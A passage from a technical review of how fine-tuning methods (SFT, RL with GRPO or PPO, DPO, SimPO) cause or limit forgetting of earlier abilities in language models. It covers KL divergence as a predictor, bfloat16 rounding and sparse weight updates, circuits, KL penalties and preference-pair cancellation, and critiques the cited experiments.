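On the news stories, a higher KL went with more forgetting, but on the biomedical texts it often went with less. Padmanabhan and colleagues see this as a challenge to the law, though they warn that six runs are few. With six runs, a correlation has to be above about 0.81 or below about −0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, and none of these correlations, positive or negative, is significant. The biomedical texts also generally caused less forgetting, which left less variation for any measurement to predict.

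A single KL value can't show which skills a model has lost, and more runs wouldn't remove this limitation. In another of their results, ordinary fine-tuning on the news stories lowered the Qwen model's score from 80.7 to 65.8 on IFEval and from 49.9 to 24.5 on mathematics. On Big-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning problems, the score fell only from 53.7 to 52.3, and on MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories, it rose slightly. All four changes happened in the same model, at the same KL from its starting point.

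The skills that declined most were those that the developers' post-training had improved most. Across benchmarks, the correlation between the earlier improvement and the later loss was between 0.83 and 0.98 for three models and 0.56 for a fourth. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning pulls a model back towards its state before post-training. Part of the correlation is automatic, because they calculate both the improvement and the loss from the same score, so an accidentally high score would increase both. But measurement error is unlikely to explain losses of 15 or 25 points.

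The law also conflicts with the pirate-talk experiment. After that training, the models must have given very little probability to their original wording, so KL(start‖trained) on chat requests should have been large, yet their mathematics suffered little. KL measures a change in vocabulary in the same way as a change in reasoning.

### Sparse updates and rounding

Distance inside the network might predict forgetting better than distance in a model's outputs, which is an imperfect guide. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that RL changed only 5% to 30% of a model's weights and left the rest effectively unchanged. They saw this in ten language models and with seven training algorithms, counting DPO as one of them. One might expect an update that changes so few weights to preserve most old abilities.

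Shenfeld and colleagues found a simpler reason for the unchanged weights, which is that rounding erased small updates. Developers often train models in bfloat16, a number format that saves memory but keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.01, neighboring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00006 apart, so adding 0.000001 to a weight of 0.01 has no effect. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in the more precise float32 format, performance was identical and the sparsity disappeared.

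Rounding can hide weight changes in two ways. If training stores the weights only in bfloat16, each small update is rounded away immediately, so even a thousand in the same direction leave the weights unchanged. If training keeps a float32 copy, the small updates accumulate, but saving the finished model in bfloat16 rounds away some of the total change.

*What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) shows both effects without RL. In SFT and DPO runs that stored a small Qwen model's weights only in bfloat16, 99% of the weights never changed at the lowest learning rate, and 36% to 46% never changed at a rate a hundred times higher. Sparse updates are therefore not unique to RL. Shiromani also repeated a published DPO run while keeping a float32 copy of the weights. Rounding the finished model to bfloat16 reset 48% of its weights to their starting values, but changed the update's estimated effect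 on the model's outputs, measured relative to that of a random change of the same size, by only about 3%. The share of unchanged weights is therefore a poor measure of how much a model's behavior has changed.

The size of the weight change can be equally misleading when comparing different kinds of training. Shiromani measured how much an update changes a model's outputs on ordinary text, compared with a random change of the same size. In released models, SFT had about 5 times the effect of a random change, RL about 400 to 1,500 times, and DPO about 400 to 23,000 times. But SFT had moved the weights by about 15% of their overall size, and RL and DPO typically by around 0.1% or less. For small changes, KL grows with the square of the distance, so an update that is a hundredth of the size and has a hundred times the effect relative to a random change still produces only a hundredth of the KL.

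Much of the contrast comes from how far each kind of training moved the weights. In Shiromani's own SFT and DPO runs, the effect per unit of weight change usually fell as the weights moved further. When both had moved a small model's weights by about 0.1%, DPO had only two to four times the effect of SFT. Shiromani measured changes in output rather than forgetting, but the results help explain why weight change predicted forgetting so poorly in ParityMNIST.

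### Where the changes fall

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) accept that rounding exaggerates the sparsity but argue that it hides a real pattern. They compared published models with their starting points, using a test designed for bfloat16. SFT had left 0.6% to 18.8% of the weights unchanged, while RL had left 36% to 92% unchanged. When they raised the learning rate in RL, most of the sparsity disappeared, as the rounding explanation predicts.

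They then looked at which weights had changed in five models that different developers had trained by RL from the same starting model. When two of these models were compared in one block of layers, 55% to 60% of the weights that had changed in either model had changed in both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. RL also tended to avoid changing *principal weights*, the largest entries in a simplified version of each weight matrix that keeps only its strongest directions. Changing these weights is known to badly damage reasoning. Zhu and colleagues report that SFT targets them.

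Their explanation starts from the small steps that RL takes. If a step changes the model's outputs by a KL of at most K, then for small K the change in the weights is at most about

√(2K/μ),

where μ is the smallest sensitivity of the outputs to any direction in which the step could go. They argue that the structure of a pretrained model then steers these small steps away from its strongest directions. The bound is weak, however, because large models have many directions that hardly affect the outputs. If the step can go in those directions, μ is close to zero and the weights could move a long way.

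Zhu and colleagues say that rounding can't be the whole cause, because their training software adds up gradients in float32. But an update is still lost if it is too small for the format in which the weight is stored. Rounding also hides more of the changes to large weights than to small ones. So even if RL were no more likely to change some weights than others, five models with the same starting weights would show overlapping patterns of change, and RL would seem to avoid principal weights, which tend to be large.

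In an experiment meant to show that the model's structure causes the pattern of weight changes, researchers rearranged some layers without changing the model's behavior. After RL, the changes in those layers overlapped with the changes in an ordinary run no more than expected by chance, while the overlap in other layers stayed high. This shows that the pattern depends on how the weights are arranged. But rearranging the layers also changes which weights are large at each position, so rounding could produce the same result.

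Zhu and colleagues also measured how far training rotated the strongest directions in each weight matrix. RL rotated them much less than SFT did, and the size of the weight changes is a more likely explanation for this than rounding. If the RL models' weights moved a hundred times less than the SFT models' weights, as in Shiromani's measurements, these directions would rotate less even if neither method preferred any direction. Comparing SFT and RL after equal movement, with float32 weights throughout, would test both explanations. It would still leave open whether the location of the changes affects forgetting, because Zhu and colleagues analyzed where the weights changed, not which old abilities the models lost.

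### Circuits and representations

A network's weights affect behavior only through the computations they perform, so changes in those computations might predict forgetting better than changes in the weights. Shenfeld and colleagues compared how language models represented random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training. On a scale where 1 means the paragraphs keep the same neighbors, the RL model scored 0.94 and an SFT model with similar accuracy on the new task scored 0.56. The paragraphs were unrelated to the training, so SFT had changed the model's representations well beyond the new task. In ParityMNIST, though, simpler measures of change in the activations predicted forgetting poorly.

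In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) studied *circuits*, the groups of components that carry out a particular computation. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on science questions and examined its attention heads, which move information between tokens. To find a circuit, they took pairs of chemistry questions that differed in one respect, such as the molecule. They replaced some heads' activity on one question with the same heads' activity on the other, and searched for a small set that was enough to change the answer.

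The starting model's circuit contained 297 heads, about half of the model's heads. The SFT model's circuit included 52% of those 297 heads, and the RL model's included 68%. Circuits this large would overlap considerably even by chance. A random set of heads the size of the SFT model's circuit would include about 46% of those 297 heads, and one the size of the RL model's would include about 51%. The SFT model's overlap is therefore barely above chance, while the RL model clearly kept part of the original circuit.

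Rojas Nunez and colleagues also report that the RL model kept more of its old skills than the SFT model, although the RL model's outputs had moved further from the starting model in KL(start‖trained). They measured KL on the old tasks, while the law concerns KL on the new one, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the law. They don't give the KL values, so the size of the difference is unknown. Their result still shows why higher KL doesn't have to mean more forgetting, since a model can change how it words its answers to old questions, which raises KL, and still answer them correctly.

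The circuits are a doubtful explanation of what the model kept. Rojas Nunez and colleagues found them using chemistry questions, which resemble the new task, and not the common-sense, programming or instruction-following tests of old skills, so a model could keep its chemistry circuit and still forget how to program.

Another complication is that they produced the RL model by continuing to train the SFT model, so the comparison is between SFT alone and SFT followed by RL. If the SFT model had already lost nearly half of the original circuit, RL must have restored some of it. They suggest that RL can repair circuits this way. But the circuit search may also give somewhat different results each time, and they don't report repeating it on the same model. Running it several times on the starting model would show how much of the gap is noise.

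### What KL can be used for

KL is most useful for comparing training runs that share a starting model and a new task. If two versions of a model have learned the task equally well, the one with the lower KL is more likely to have kept its old abilities. A sudden rise in KL during training is also a good reason to stop and test the model. Both uses require only prompts from the new task, plus answers from the starting model if the measure is KL(start‖trained). The results on Self-SFT and SFT suggest that small differences in KL are weak evidence of a difference in forgetting.

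Measuring KL can't replace testing the abilities that matter. A developer who needs a model to keep refusing dangerous requests has to test its refusals, because the model could lose them at a KL where it keeps most of its other skills. Mixing old examples into the training data could also weaken the link between KL and forgetting, because they could help a model keep an old skill without making its answers on the new task any more like its original ones. None of the five methods in ParityMNIST included such examples.

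Whether a large KL causes forgetting is harder to establish. For each training step in ParityMNIST, Shenfeld and colleagues measured how much KL changed on the digits and how closely the update matched the direction that would most quickly damage clothing recognition. Steps that changed KL more tended to match that direction more closely. This correlation appears within a single run, so the law isn't just a product of comparing different methods. But something else could cause both the KL change and the forgetting, such as training answers that force the network to rebuild features the two tasks share.

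The ideal-target test comes closer to testing whether KL causes forgetting, because Shenfeld and colleagues chose the labels to keep KL low. But different labels also change what the network has to learn, and any effect of that change on forgetting would look like an effect of KL. A clearer test would train language models on answers that differ in reasoning style or familiarity, while matching the models' accuracy and KL on the new task. If the models then forgot different amounts, KL could not be the whole cause. Shenfeld and colleagues say they can't explain the mechanism by which larger shifts on a new task disrupt old knowledge, and they don't know whether the law holds for the largest models.

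## What a penalty for leaving the starting model adds

RL on a model's own fresh answers tends to keep the model close to where it started. Many RL recipes also subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from the starting model, and DPO builds a similar penalty into its loss. Experiments that remove the penalty from RL, or add one to SFT, suggest that it is usually a much smaller reason why RL forgets less than SFT than where the training answers come from.

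### How the penalty works

Penalized RL maximizes

average reward − β · KL(trained‖start).

The penalty is zero at first and grows as the model moves away, and β sets the price of each nat of distance. If p₀ is the starting model's distribution and r(y) the reward for answer y, the best possible distribution is the RL target described earlier:

p*(y) = p₀(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof, which Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan give in an appendix, takes one substitution. The formula implies that log p₀(y) = log p*(y) − r(y)/β + log Z. Putting this into the KL term cancels the average reward and leaves

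average reward − β · KL(p‖p₀) = β · log Z − β · KL(p‖p*).

Only the last term depends on the trained distribution p, and it is zero only when p equals p*.

When correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the formula multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β). For a model that starts with 42% of its answers correct, this gives:

| β | Odds multiplied by | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 66% |
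| 0.5 | 7.4 | 84% |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 99.99% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | About 3 errors in a billion |

A β of 0.05 therefore hardly limits accuracy. The nearest always-correct distribution is 0.87 nats from the starting model, so moving there raises the reward by 0.58 and adds a penalty of 0.04. An always-correct distribution 20 nats away would add a penalty of 1, which cancels the whole reward and leaves a lower total than no training would. The penalty mainly rules out distant solutions, which RL on fresh answers seldom moves the model toward even without a penalty.

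*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* proves that a KL penalty in either order keeps the best achievable accuracy below 100% if the starting model makes mistakes. The size of the shortfall depends on the order. In this example, with a β of 0.05, the shortfall is negligible with KL(trained‖start), but KL(start‖trained) would limit accuracy to about 97%.

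### The same penalty inside DPO

To derive DPO from the penalized objective, Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula for the reward:

r(y) = β · log( p*(y) / p₀(y) ) + β · log Z.

Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so subtracting one reward from the other cancels it. The difference is the margin m in the DPO loss. The loss comes from assuming that people prefer y⁺ to y⁻ with probability σ(m) and fitting the model to the recorded preferences.

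In this derivation, a larger β holds the model closer to the reference model. Suppose people prefer one answer 90% of the time, which corresponds to a margin of 2.2. The model then has to raise the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one by a factor of 81 if β is 0.5, and by a factor of about 3.5 billion if β is 0.1.

In practice, the penalty restrains the model less than this suggests. Preference datasets usually record one judgment per pair, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows and never reaches a minimum. So how far the model moves also depends on the learning rate and the length of training.

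### Removing the penalty from GRPO

Chen and colleagues ran GRPO with the penalty (β = 0.05) and without it (β = 0). The trade-offs between gain and drop were similar for every task and model, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. Even with the penalty, the Llama models forgot most under GRPO when trained on IFEval. The reward may be part of the reason, because a program that checks a word limit accepts a bad reply of the right length and so does little to keep the replies good. But Qwen models trained on the same task had similar trade-offs with and without the penalty.

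The RL models that Shenfeld and colleagues trained without a penalty also forgot little, so the penalty probably doesn't explain RL's advantage on a single task.

The penalty seems to matter more over a long sequence of tasks. Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on seven sets of questions about images, one after another. They compared GRPO with β at 0.01, GRPO without a penalty, and SFT. The table gives accuracy in percent at the end of the sequence:

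| Test | Starting model | GRPO with penalty | GRPO without penalty | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the seven trained tasks | 49.5 | 60.0 | 59.5 | 54.0 |
| MMMU (university-level questions with images), reasoning first | 52.1 | 54.2 | 52.2 | 40.1 |
| MMLU-Pro, reasoning first | 47.5 | 48.3 | 45.2 | 30.6 |
| POPE, reasoning first | 86.6 | 88.5 | 74.2 | 81.4 |
| POPE, answering directly | 82.2 | 84.0 | 87.6 | 81.5 |

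Removing the penalty lowered the score on the trained tasks by only half a point. However, training without it became unstable on the last three tasks, and Lai and colleagues had to restart from earlier checkpoints several times before it converged. The 59.5% leaves out these failed attempts, so it makes training without a penalty look more reliable than it was.

POPE tests whether a model claims to see objects that aren't in a picture. The model trained without the penalty did worse than the SFT model when it reasoned before answering, but better than the starting model when it answered directly. It could evidently still recognize the objects, so training had probably damaged its reasoning. Lai and colleagues conclude that the penalty mainly stabilizes training and isn't the main protection against forgetting. Their conclusion fits the results on the trained tasks, but the POPE result suggests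 that the penalty can also protect an ability outside those tasks.

### Changing a model's stance

A penalty might also matter more when training rewards answers that the starting model rarely gives. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied this with political and moral questions. They trained base models by SFT on Alpaca or on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5. They then used the resulting models as the starting models for DPO, SimPO or PPO, an older RL method that here used a learned reward and a KL penalty. They used GPT-4o to classify replies to 550 questions as supporting, opposing or neutral on topics such as immigration and the death penalty.

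With two standard preference datasets, none of the three methods changed the model's stances much. The preferred and rejected answers in those datasets mostly took similar stances, so they gave the model little reason to change. Bhatia and colleagues therefore generated pairs of answers to 9,453 prompts, with one answer supporting a position and the other opposing it. In some runs they marked the supporting answers as preferred, and in others the opposing ones. The table shows the average change over eleven topics, in percentage points, for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model first trained on WildChat:

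| Method | Restraint | Learning rate | Rise in support when preferred | Rise in opposition when preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | KL penalty, β = 0.05 | 0.0000005 | 0 | 5 |
| DPO | Reference model, β = 0.1 | 0.00001 | 42 | 49 |
| SimPO | None | 0.0000005 | 17 | 1 |

Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small changes in stance to its penalty. Their best evidence is that PPO changed stances more when they lowered β, the penalty's weight. The comparison between methods is much weaker evidence, because DPO changed stances the most even though it has a reference model, while SimPO changed them much less without one. DPO's learning rate was 20 times that of PPO and SimPO, which could explain much of the difference.

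The formula for the best distribution also gives reason to doubt that the penalty is the main cause. With β at 0.05, if one answer earns 0.25 more reward than another, its odds relative to the other should be multiplied by about 150. PPO therefore probably stopped well short of its optimum, unless the learned reward barely distinguished the two stances.

PPO didn't always preserve stances either. In models first trained on Alpaca, it raised opposition by 36 points on average when opposing answers were the preferred ones, compared with 27 for DPO. (*Value Drifts* lists identical changes for a Llama and a Qwen model in this experiment, so at least one set is probably an error.)

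According to Bhatia and colleagues, DPO amplifies stances that SFT already favored and moves the model only partway towards others. On immigration, DPO raised support by 53 points and opposition by 46, which fits this pattern. But on abortion, it raised support by 84 points and opposition by 90, so the pattern doesn't hold for every topic.

Their description of β is also inconsistent. They say that a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference model in PPO, which is the usual reading, but that a *smaller* β does so in DPO. They report that runs with different values confirmed the DPO claim. This contradicts the derivation of DPO, but short training runs could produce this pattern. The weight on each answer starts at 0.5β, so a small β makes the first updates weaker, although common optimizers cancel much of this effect. A very low β can also break a model, and GPT-4o might have classified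 its garbled replies as neutral. The result may be accurate for those runs, but it is a poor reason to lower β in DPO to keep a model close to its starting point.

### Restraining SFT

Adding the penalty to SFT doesn't reliably make it forget as little as RL does. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) reports training Qwen3-8B on financial and scientific questions with the SFT loss plus λ·KL(trained‖start), where λ was 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1. Weak penalties left forgetting almost unchanged, and stronger ones could reduce learning without restoring earlier abilities. The five tests of earlier abilities covered knowledge, mathematics, programming and instruction following, but not resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

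The paper promotes a rival method, which restricts the directions in which the weights can change, but a simple calculation makes its result plausible. Suppose the training answers always continue with a token that the starting model gave a 10% probability. With λ at 0.1, the loss is lowest when the trained model gives that token 99.96%, so the penalty has almost no effect. With λ at 1, the best value is about 48%, so the model learns much less. In RL, the model can earn the reward and keep the penalty small by choosing a correct answer close to its old ones. SFT trains the model to produce particular wording, so the penalty can't steer it to a different correct answer that is closer to its old ones.

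Thede and colleagues found a similar conflict with two restraints other than a KL penalty. They blended the weights of SFT models with those of the starting models, and they also trained models with LoRA, varying the size of the additions. Stronger restraint reduced both forgetting and the gain on legal work. Other ways of blending the weights produced the same trade-off, as did lowering LoRA's learning rate.

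Thede and colleagues suggest that DPO forgot less than SFT in their experiments because it uses a reference model. Their matched comparison can't establish this, because DPO also trains the model against rejected answers and SFT doesn't. Testing SimPO on the same data would have helped separate the two effects, since it trains against rejected answers without a reference model.

### When the penalty binds, and what it misses

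The penalty adds little when the model trains on its own fresh answers and can earn the reward without moving far from the starting model. It starts to constrain training when β times the distance moved is large compared with the available reward. Small changes per token can add up to a large distance over a long answer. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that most of its fine-tuning runs stayed within a KL of 0.3 per token. At that limit, a 200-token answer would have a total KL of 60. With a β of 0.05, the penalty would be three times the reward for a correct answer.

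The penalty can also matter when all the answers in a GRPO group earn the same reward. Those answers contribute nothing to the reward part of the update, but the penalty still pulls the model back toward the starting model. In a long run, this could correct some of the drift that builds up from noisy updates, which may be why Lai and colleagues saw instability only late in their sequence.

Even a strong penalty compares the trained model with the starting model only on the training prompts. If training on number puzzles also makes the model more willing to help with a crime, that change adds nothing to the penalty. The penalty may still help indirectly, since limiting changes in the puzzle answers can also limit changes to the shared weights. But a small KL on the training prompts doesn't guarantee a small KL on other prompts.

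Developers can also apply the penalty to prompts outside the new task. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization* proposes collecting the starting model's correct answers to a separate set of prompts, then penalizing changes in their relative probabilities while the model trains on the new task. Changes in the probabilities of wrong answers aren't penalized. The paper reports that this method balances learning and retention better than existing penalties do. Developers need a way to check answers to the extra prompts and must decide in advance which abilities those prompts should cover.

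## What pushing down rejected answers does

Unlike SFT, DPO has a reference model and pushes down rejected answers. Pushing them down can limit forgetting, because anything the preferred and rejected answers have in common cancels out in the update. But experiments suggest that this protects a model less reliably than training on freshly generated answers does. It can also make even the preferred answer less likely.

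### What cancels in a pair

The DPO loss for one pair is −log σ(m). The derivative of log σ(m) is σ(−m), and the reference model's probabilities are constants, so the gradient of m contains only the trained model's terms:

∇m = β · ( ∇ log p(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log p(y⁻ | x) ).

Training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss:

update = β · σ(−m) · ( ∇ log p(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log p(y⁻ | x) ).

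(In Rafailov and colleagues' appendix, the two answers appear in the wrong order inside σ, which would give the most weight to pairs the model already ranks correctly. *A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing Bad Examples* (2024) derives the same update with the correct sign.)

A log-linear model shows what the subtraction removes. In this kind of model, each answer y has a list of features φ(y), each feature has one adjustable weight, and an answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of its weighted features. The gradient is then

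∇ log p(y) = φ(y) − (average features of the model's current answers).

Suppose that there are two features. The task feature is 1 if the answer is correct, and the style feature is 1 if the answer is in the style of some outside teacher. The model is correct 20% of the time and uses the teacher's style 10% of the time, so its average is (0.2, 0.1). The table shows how hard each kind of training pushes on the two features, leaving out DPO's factor β · σ(−m):

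| Training | Calculation | Push on task | Push on style |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the teacher's correct answer | (1, 1) − (0.2, 0.1) | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| DPO, rejected answer wrong and in the teacher's style | (1, 1) − (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| DPO, rejected answer wrong and in the model's own style | (1, 1) − (0, 0) | 1 | 1 |

SFT on a teacher's answers pushes the model more strongly toward the teacher's style than toward doing the task. In DPO, the style push cancels only when both answers share the teacher's style, as they do when the teacher wrote both. If the model wrote the rejected answer, the push returns in full. In a real network, the push cancels only approximately even when the styles match, because training also changes the network's features.

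Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, ran an experiment that comes close to this calculation. Their single feature was the number of bold section headings in a reply. Llama 3.2 3B used 5.9 on average, and they trained it on replies with two, three or nine:

| Training | Push predicted by the formula | Headings per reply afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on 9 headings | 9 − 5.9 = 3.1 | 24.6 |
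| SFT on 3 headings | 3 − 5.9 = −2.9 | 4.4 |
| SFT on 2 headings | 2 − 5.9 = −3.9 | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 2 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 preferred to 3 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 3 | 3 − 3 = 0 | 6.1 |

Every change has the predicted sign. The last row is direct evidence of cancellation, because the replies in those pairs had fewer headings than the model's own, yet the model kept using headings as before.

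A drawback of DPO is that nothing in its update stops the model at three headings, because the model's average heading count has canceled out. Only the factor σ(−m) slows the model down, and this one reached 81.1 headings by turning nearly every word into a heading. By contrast, SFT's push should shrink as the model's average approaches that of the training answers, although SFT on nine headings overshot, which the formula doesn't explain.

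### Why fresh answers leave style alone

In the log-linear model, reinforcement learning on fresh answers also avoids a style push, even without negative weights. The average push on a feature is

average of (reward × feature) − (average reward) × (average feature),

which is the covariance between the reward and the feature. Suppose that correct answers earn 1 and that style has no bearing on correctness. The push on the task is then 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the push on style is 0.02 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.

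RL pushes the model toward or away from a style whenever that style correlates with reward among the model's own answers. A model that reasons best in its own style will earn more reward when it uses that style, so RL will strengthen it. This should do little harm to old abilities that depend on the same style.

Liang and colleagues' linear model shows how training that changes style can also cause wrong answers. Each answer is a single token with one of two meanings, and each meaning has several wordings. The model scores each wording based on the prompt and outputs the one with the highest score.

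Suppose the right answer to an old prompt is "no". "No" and "nope" both score 2.0, while "yes" and "yeah" both score 1.5. On a new task, the teacher always uses "yeah" for positive answers, but uses "no" and "nope" equally often for negative ones. If SFT raises the score of "yeah" by 0.8 and lowers that of "yes" by 0.8, the average score for a positive answer is still 1.5. But "yeah" now scores 2.3, above the 2.0 for "no" and "nope", so the model gets the old prompt wrong. The learned preference for "yeah" over "yes" affects old prompts if they have something in common with the new ones.

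Liang and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the model starts with perfect accuracy and every training answer is correct. They assume that the new task's prompts have a nonzero average and that the teacher's preference is stronger for one meaning than for the other. For some period of training, SFT then causes errors on both the old and the new task, while RL causes none. With unlimited data and small enough steps, the errors eventually disappear.

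They also prove that, for any given prompt, both methods change the average scores of the two meanings in the same direction. RL's step equals SFT's multiplied by the model's current probability of a correct meaning. A model that is right 10% of the time therefore learns a tenth as fast from RL as from SFT, which is consistent with RL's slower learning in practice.

In simulations with eight tasks where each update averaged over 10,000 prompts, SFT caused forgetting at every learning rate, while RL caused none. This gap disappeared when the teachers had no preferred wordings. With only 25 prompts per task, RL also caused forgetting, though less than SFT.

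RL's perfect result depends on the starting model having no preference between wordings, which isn't true of any real language model. If the model already favors one correct wording, RL raises that wording's score fastest and strengthens the preference. The proofs also don't cover DPO. Each wording in the theoretical model has its own weights, so "yeah" and "nope" share no style that a preference pair could cancel. The theoretical model supports the idea that style can cause forgetting, but it doesn't show that rejected answers prevent it.

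### Testing contrast against fresh answers

Shenfeld and colleagues tested all four cells of the two-by-two grid on the chemistry questions. For SimPO, they used the SFT answers as the preferred ones and another model's wrong answers as the rejected ones. (They had first considered simply raising the probability of correct answers and lowering that of wrong ones, but this was too unstable.)

SimPO resembled SFT in both its trade-off between learning and forgetting and its KL divergence from the starting model. REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 resembled GRPO on both measures. Adding rejected answers to outside data therefore didn't prevent forgetting, and removing negative weights from training on fresh answers didn't cause it. The experiment used only one task and one 3-billion-parameter model, but it is the most direct comparison of the effects of fresh answers and negative weights.

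Lai and colleagues attribute RL's better results to how it weights answers. Of their two critics, Shenfeld and colleagues take this claim to be about learning from negative examples, while Chen and colleagues take it to be about a particular way of estimating the advantage. Both cite a 2025 version of the paper. In the June 2026 version, Lai and colleagues credit *selective updates*. When all the answers in a GRPO group earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them, whereas SFT still pushes the model toward the given answer, even if the model has already mastered the question or has no chance of solving it.

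SFT barely changes answers that the model already gives with high probability, so the contrast with GRPO is overstated for those answers. The two methods do differ when the model is right but words its answer differently from the training data, because SFT changes the wording and GRPO leaves it alone. In this case, selective updates protect the model by not pushing it toward a different style.

Lai and colleagues' evidence mostly concerns learning. They sorted problems by whether the starting model solved them at least once in several attempts. Training on solvable problems was stable, while accuracy on unsolved ones rose at first and then fell. They say that unsolved problems leave only noise to learn from, but the model may also have been learning format, which counts for 10% of their reward, with accuracy counting for the other 90%. If all eight answers in a group are wrong and one is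 also badly formatted, dividing by the standard deviation gives the answers the same weights as if seven were right and one wrong. Unsolved problems could therefore have trained format as strongly as solvable ones trained accuracy.

Removing the unsolved problems increased the average drop from each task's best score, from 2.3 points to 4.5. If noise from these problems caused forgetting, the drop should have shrunk. On a shorter sequence of two tasks, however, the filtered data caused less forgetting than a random sample of the same size (0.3 points against 0.8). Each result comes from a single run.

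Their comparison of three RL methods raises a further difficulty. ReMax weights an answer by its reward minus the reward of the answer the model gives when it always picks the most probable token. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other answers in the group. The table shows results after seven tasks:

| Method | Average on the trained tasks | Average loss from each task's best score | MMLU-Pro, reasoning first |
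|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 49.5 | – | 47.5 |
| SFT | 54.0 | 10.4 | 30.6 |
| ReMax | 53.9 | 3.8 | 35.4 |
| RLOO | 59.6 | 2.1 | 45.1 |
| GRPO | 60.0 | 2.3 | 48.3 |

ReMax uses fresh answers and negative weights, and makes no reward-based update when the two rewards are equal. These proposed protections were not enough to prevent a 12-point loss on MMLU-Pro, compared with a 17-point loss after SFT. When the model answered directly, its score rose slightly, from 40.0 to 41.0, so the damage was probably to its reasoning. One likely cause is noise, because ReMax compares only two answers at a time.

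Chen and colleagues responded to Lai and colleagues by citing their own runs with REINFORCE, which does not compare answers with each other and still updates the model when every answer is correct. Models trained with REINFORCE generally learned less than those trained with GRPO and forgot about as little. Chen and colleagues conclude that the advantage estimate mainly affects how much a model learns, and that fresh answers prevent forgetting.

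Their results don't rule out a benefit from contrast. When they trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on IFEval, REINFORCE and GRPO achieved almost the same gain, but the drop was 7.7 points with REINFORCE and 3.4 with GRPO. That difference is small compared with the drop after SFT.

### Why DPO on fixed pairs can still be milder than SFT

DPO on fixed pairs often causes less forgetting than SFT, as Thede and colleagues found on legal and medical data. Yet if contrast does so little for outside data, the two should cause about the same amount.

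Geng and colleagues found the same with general chat data. They took UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts with ranked answers from many models, and removed the answers from models about as strong as Llama 3.2 3B or stronger. They then trained two Llama models on what remained. SFT used only the preferred answers, and DPO used the same answers paired with rejected ones. The table gives the average score on eight benchmarks:

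| Model | Before training | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

On AlpacaEval 2, a test of conversation, the 8-billion-parameter model's score fell from 24.9 to 8.9 after SFT but rose to 26.3 after DPO. Both methods used preferred answers from weaker models, so those answers alone can't explain the damage. The cancellation argument could explain DPO's success, since weaknesses common to both answers cancel out, leaving the difference in quality. Geng and colleagues prove a version of this for logistic regression, in which the difference between two poor teachers can improve a better student. The experiment had no separate new task, so it can't show how much forgetting each method causes for the same gain.

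The conflict with Shenfeld and colleagues' SimPO result may come from differences in the preference pairs and the loss. The explanation that follows is an inference, because no one has tested it directly.

**Sources of the pairs.** If one source wrote all the preferred answers and another wrote all the rejected ones, the difference in style would point the same way in every pair and would not cancel, as in the last row of the first table. This may have been true of Shenfeld and colleagues' correct and wrong answers. In UltraFeedback, the same model's answers can be preferred in one pair and rejected in another, so differences in style should partly average out.

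The reference model gives every DPO pair the same starting weight. In Shenfeld and colleagues' version of SimPO, the starting weight depends on how probable each answer already is under the model. A pair gets a weight of about 0.0001 if its preferred answer starts 10 nats more probable than the rejected one, and almost 1 if it starts 10 nats less probable. Training would then concentrate on pairs whose preferred answer starts out less probable than the rejected one.

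Training DPO and SimPO on the same pairs would test the effect of the reference model. Repeating both runs with pairs from one outside model, then from two, would test the effect of style.

Some informal evidence also comes from comments in an online forum, which give few details. One of the researchers behind the Alpaca experiments reports that DPO on another model's answers did not damage the student but taught it a narrower range of behaviors than SFT did. In one test, a small Llama model wrote the preferred answers in pirate talk and the rejected ones in ordinary English. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on these pairs did not learn to talk like a pirate. Lowering β produced some pirate talk but damaged the model's chat and mathematics, and some replies consisted of endlessly repeated punctuation.

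The cancellation argument alone predicts the opposite, because pirate talk was the main difference between the answers and should have received the full push. A likely explanation is that pirate talk was too rare in the student's own replies. The student could instead widen the margin by making the Llama model's ordinary answers less probable and its own ordinary answers more probable. Another commenter's result fits this explanation. They added an instruction to play a fictional character to the training and test prompts, and a larger Qwen model then talked like a pirate in about 60% of replies. In Geng and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the Llama model already used headings, and DPO greatly amplified them.

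### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

The DPO loss falls whenever the margin between the preferred and rejected answers grows, even if both become less probable. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call a fall in the preferred answer's probability *likelihood displacement*. This is harmless if the probability moves to an equally good answer, but it can also move to an answer with the opposite meaning.

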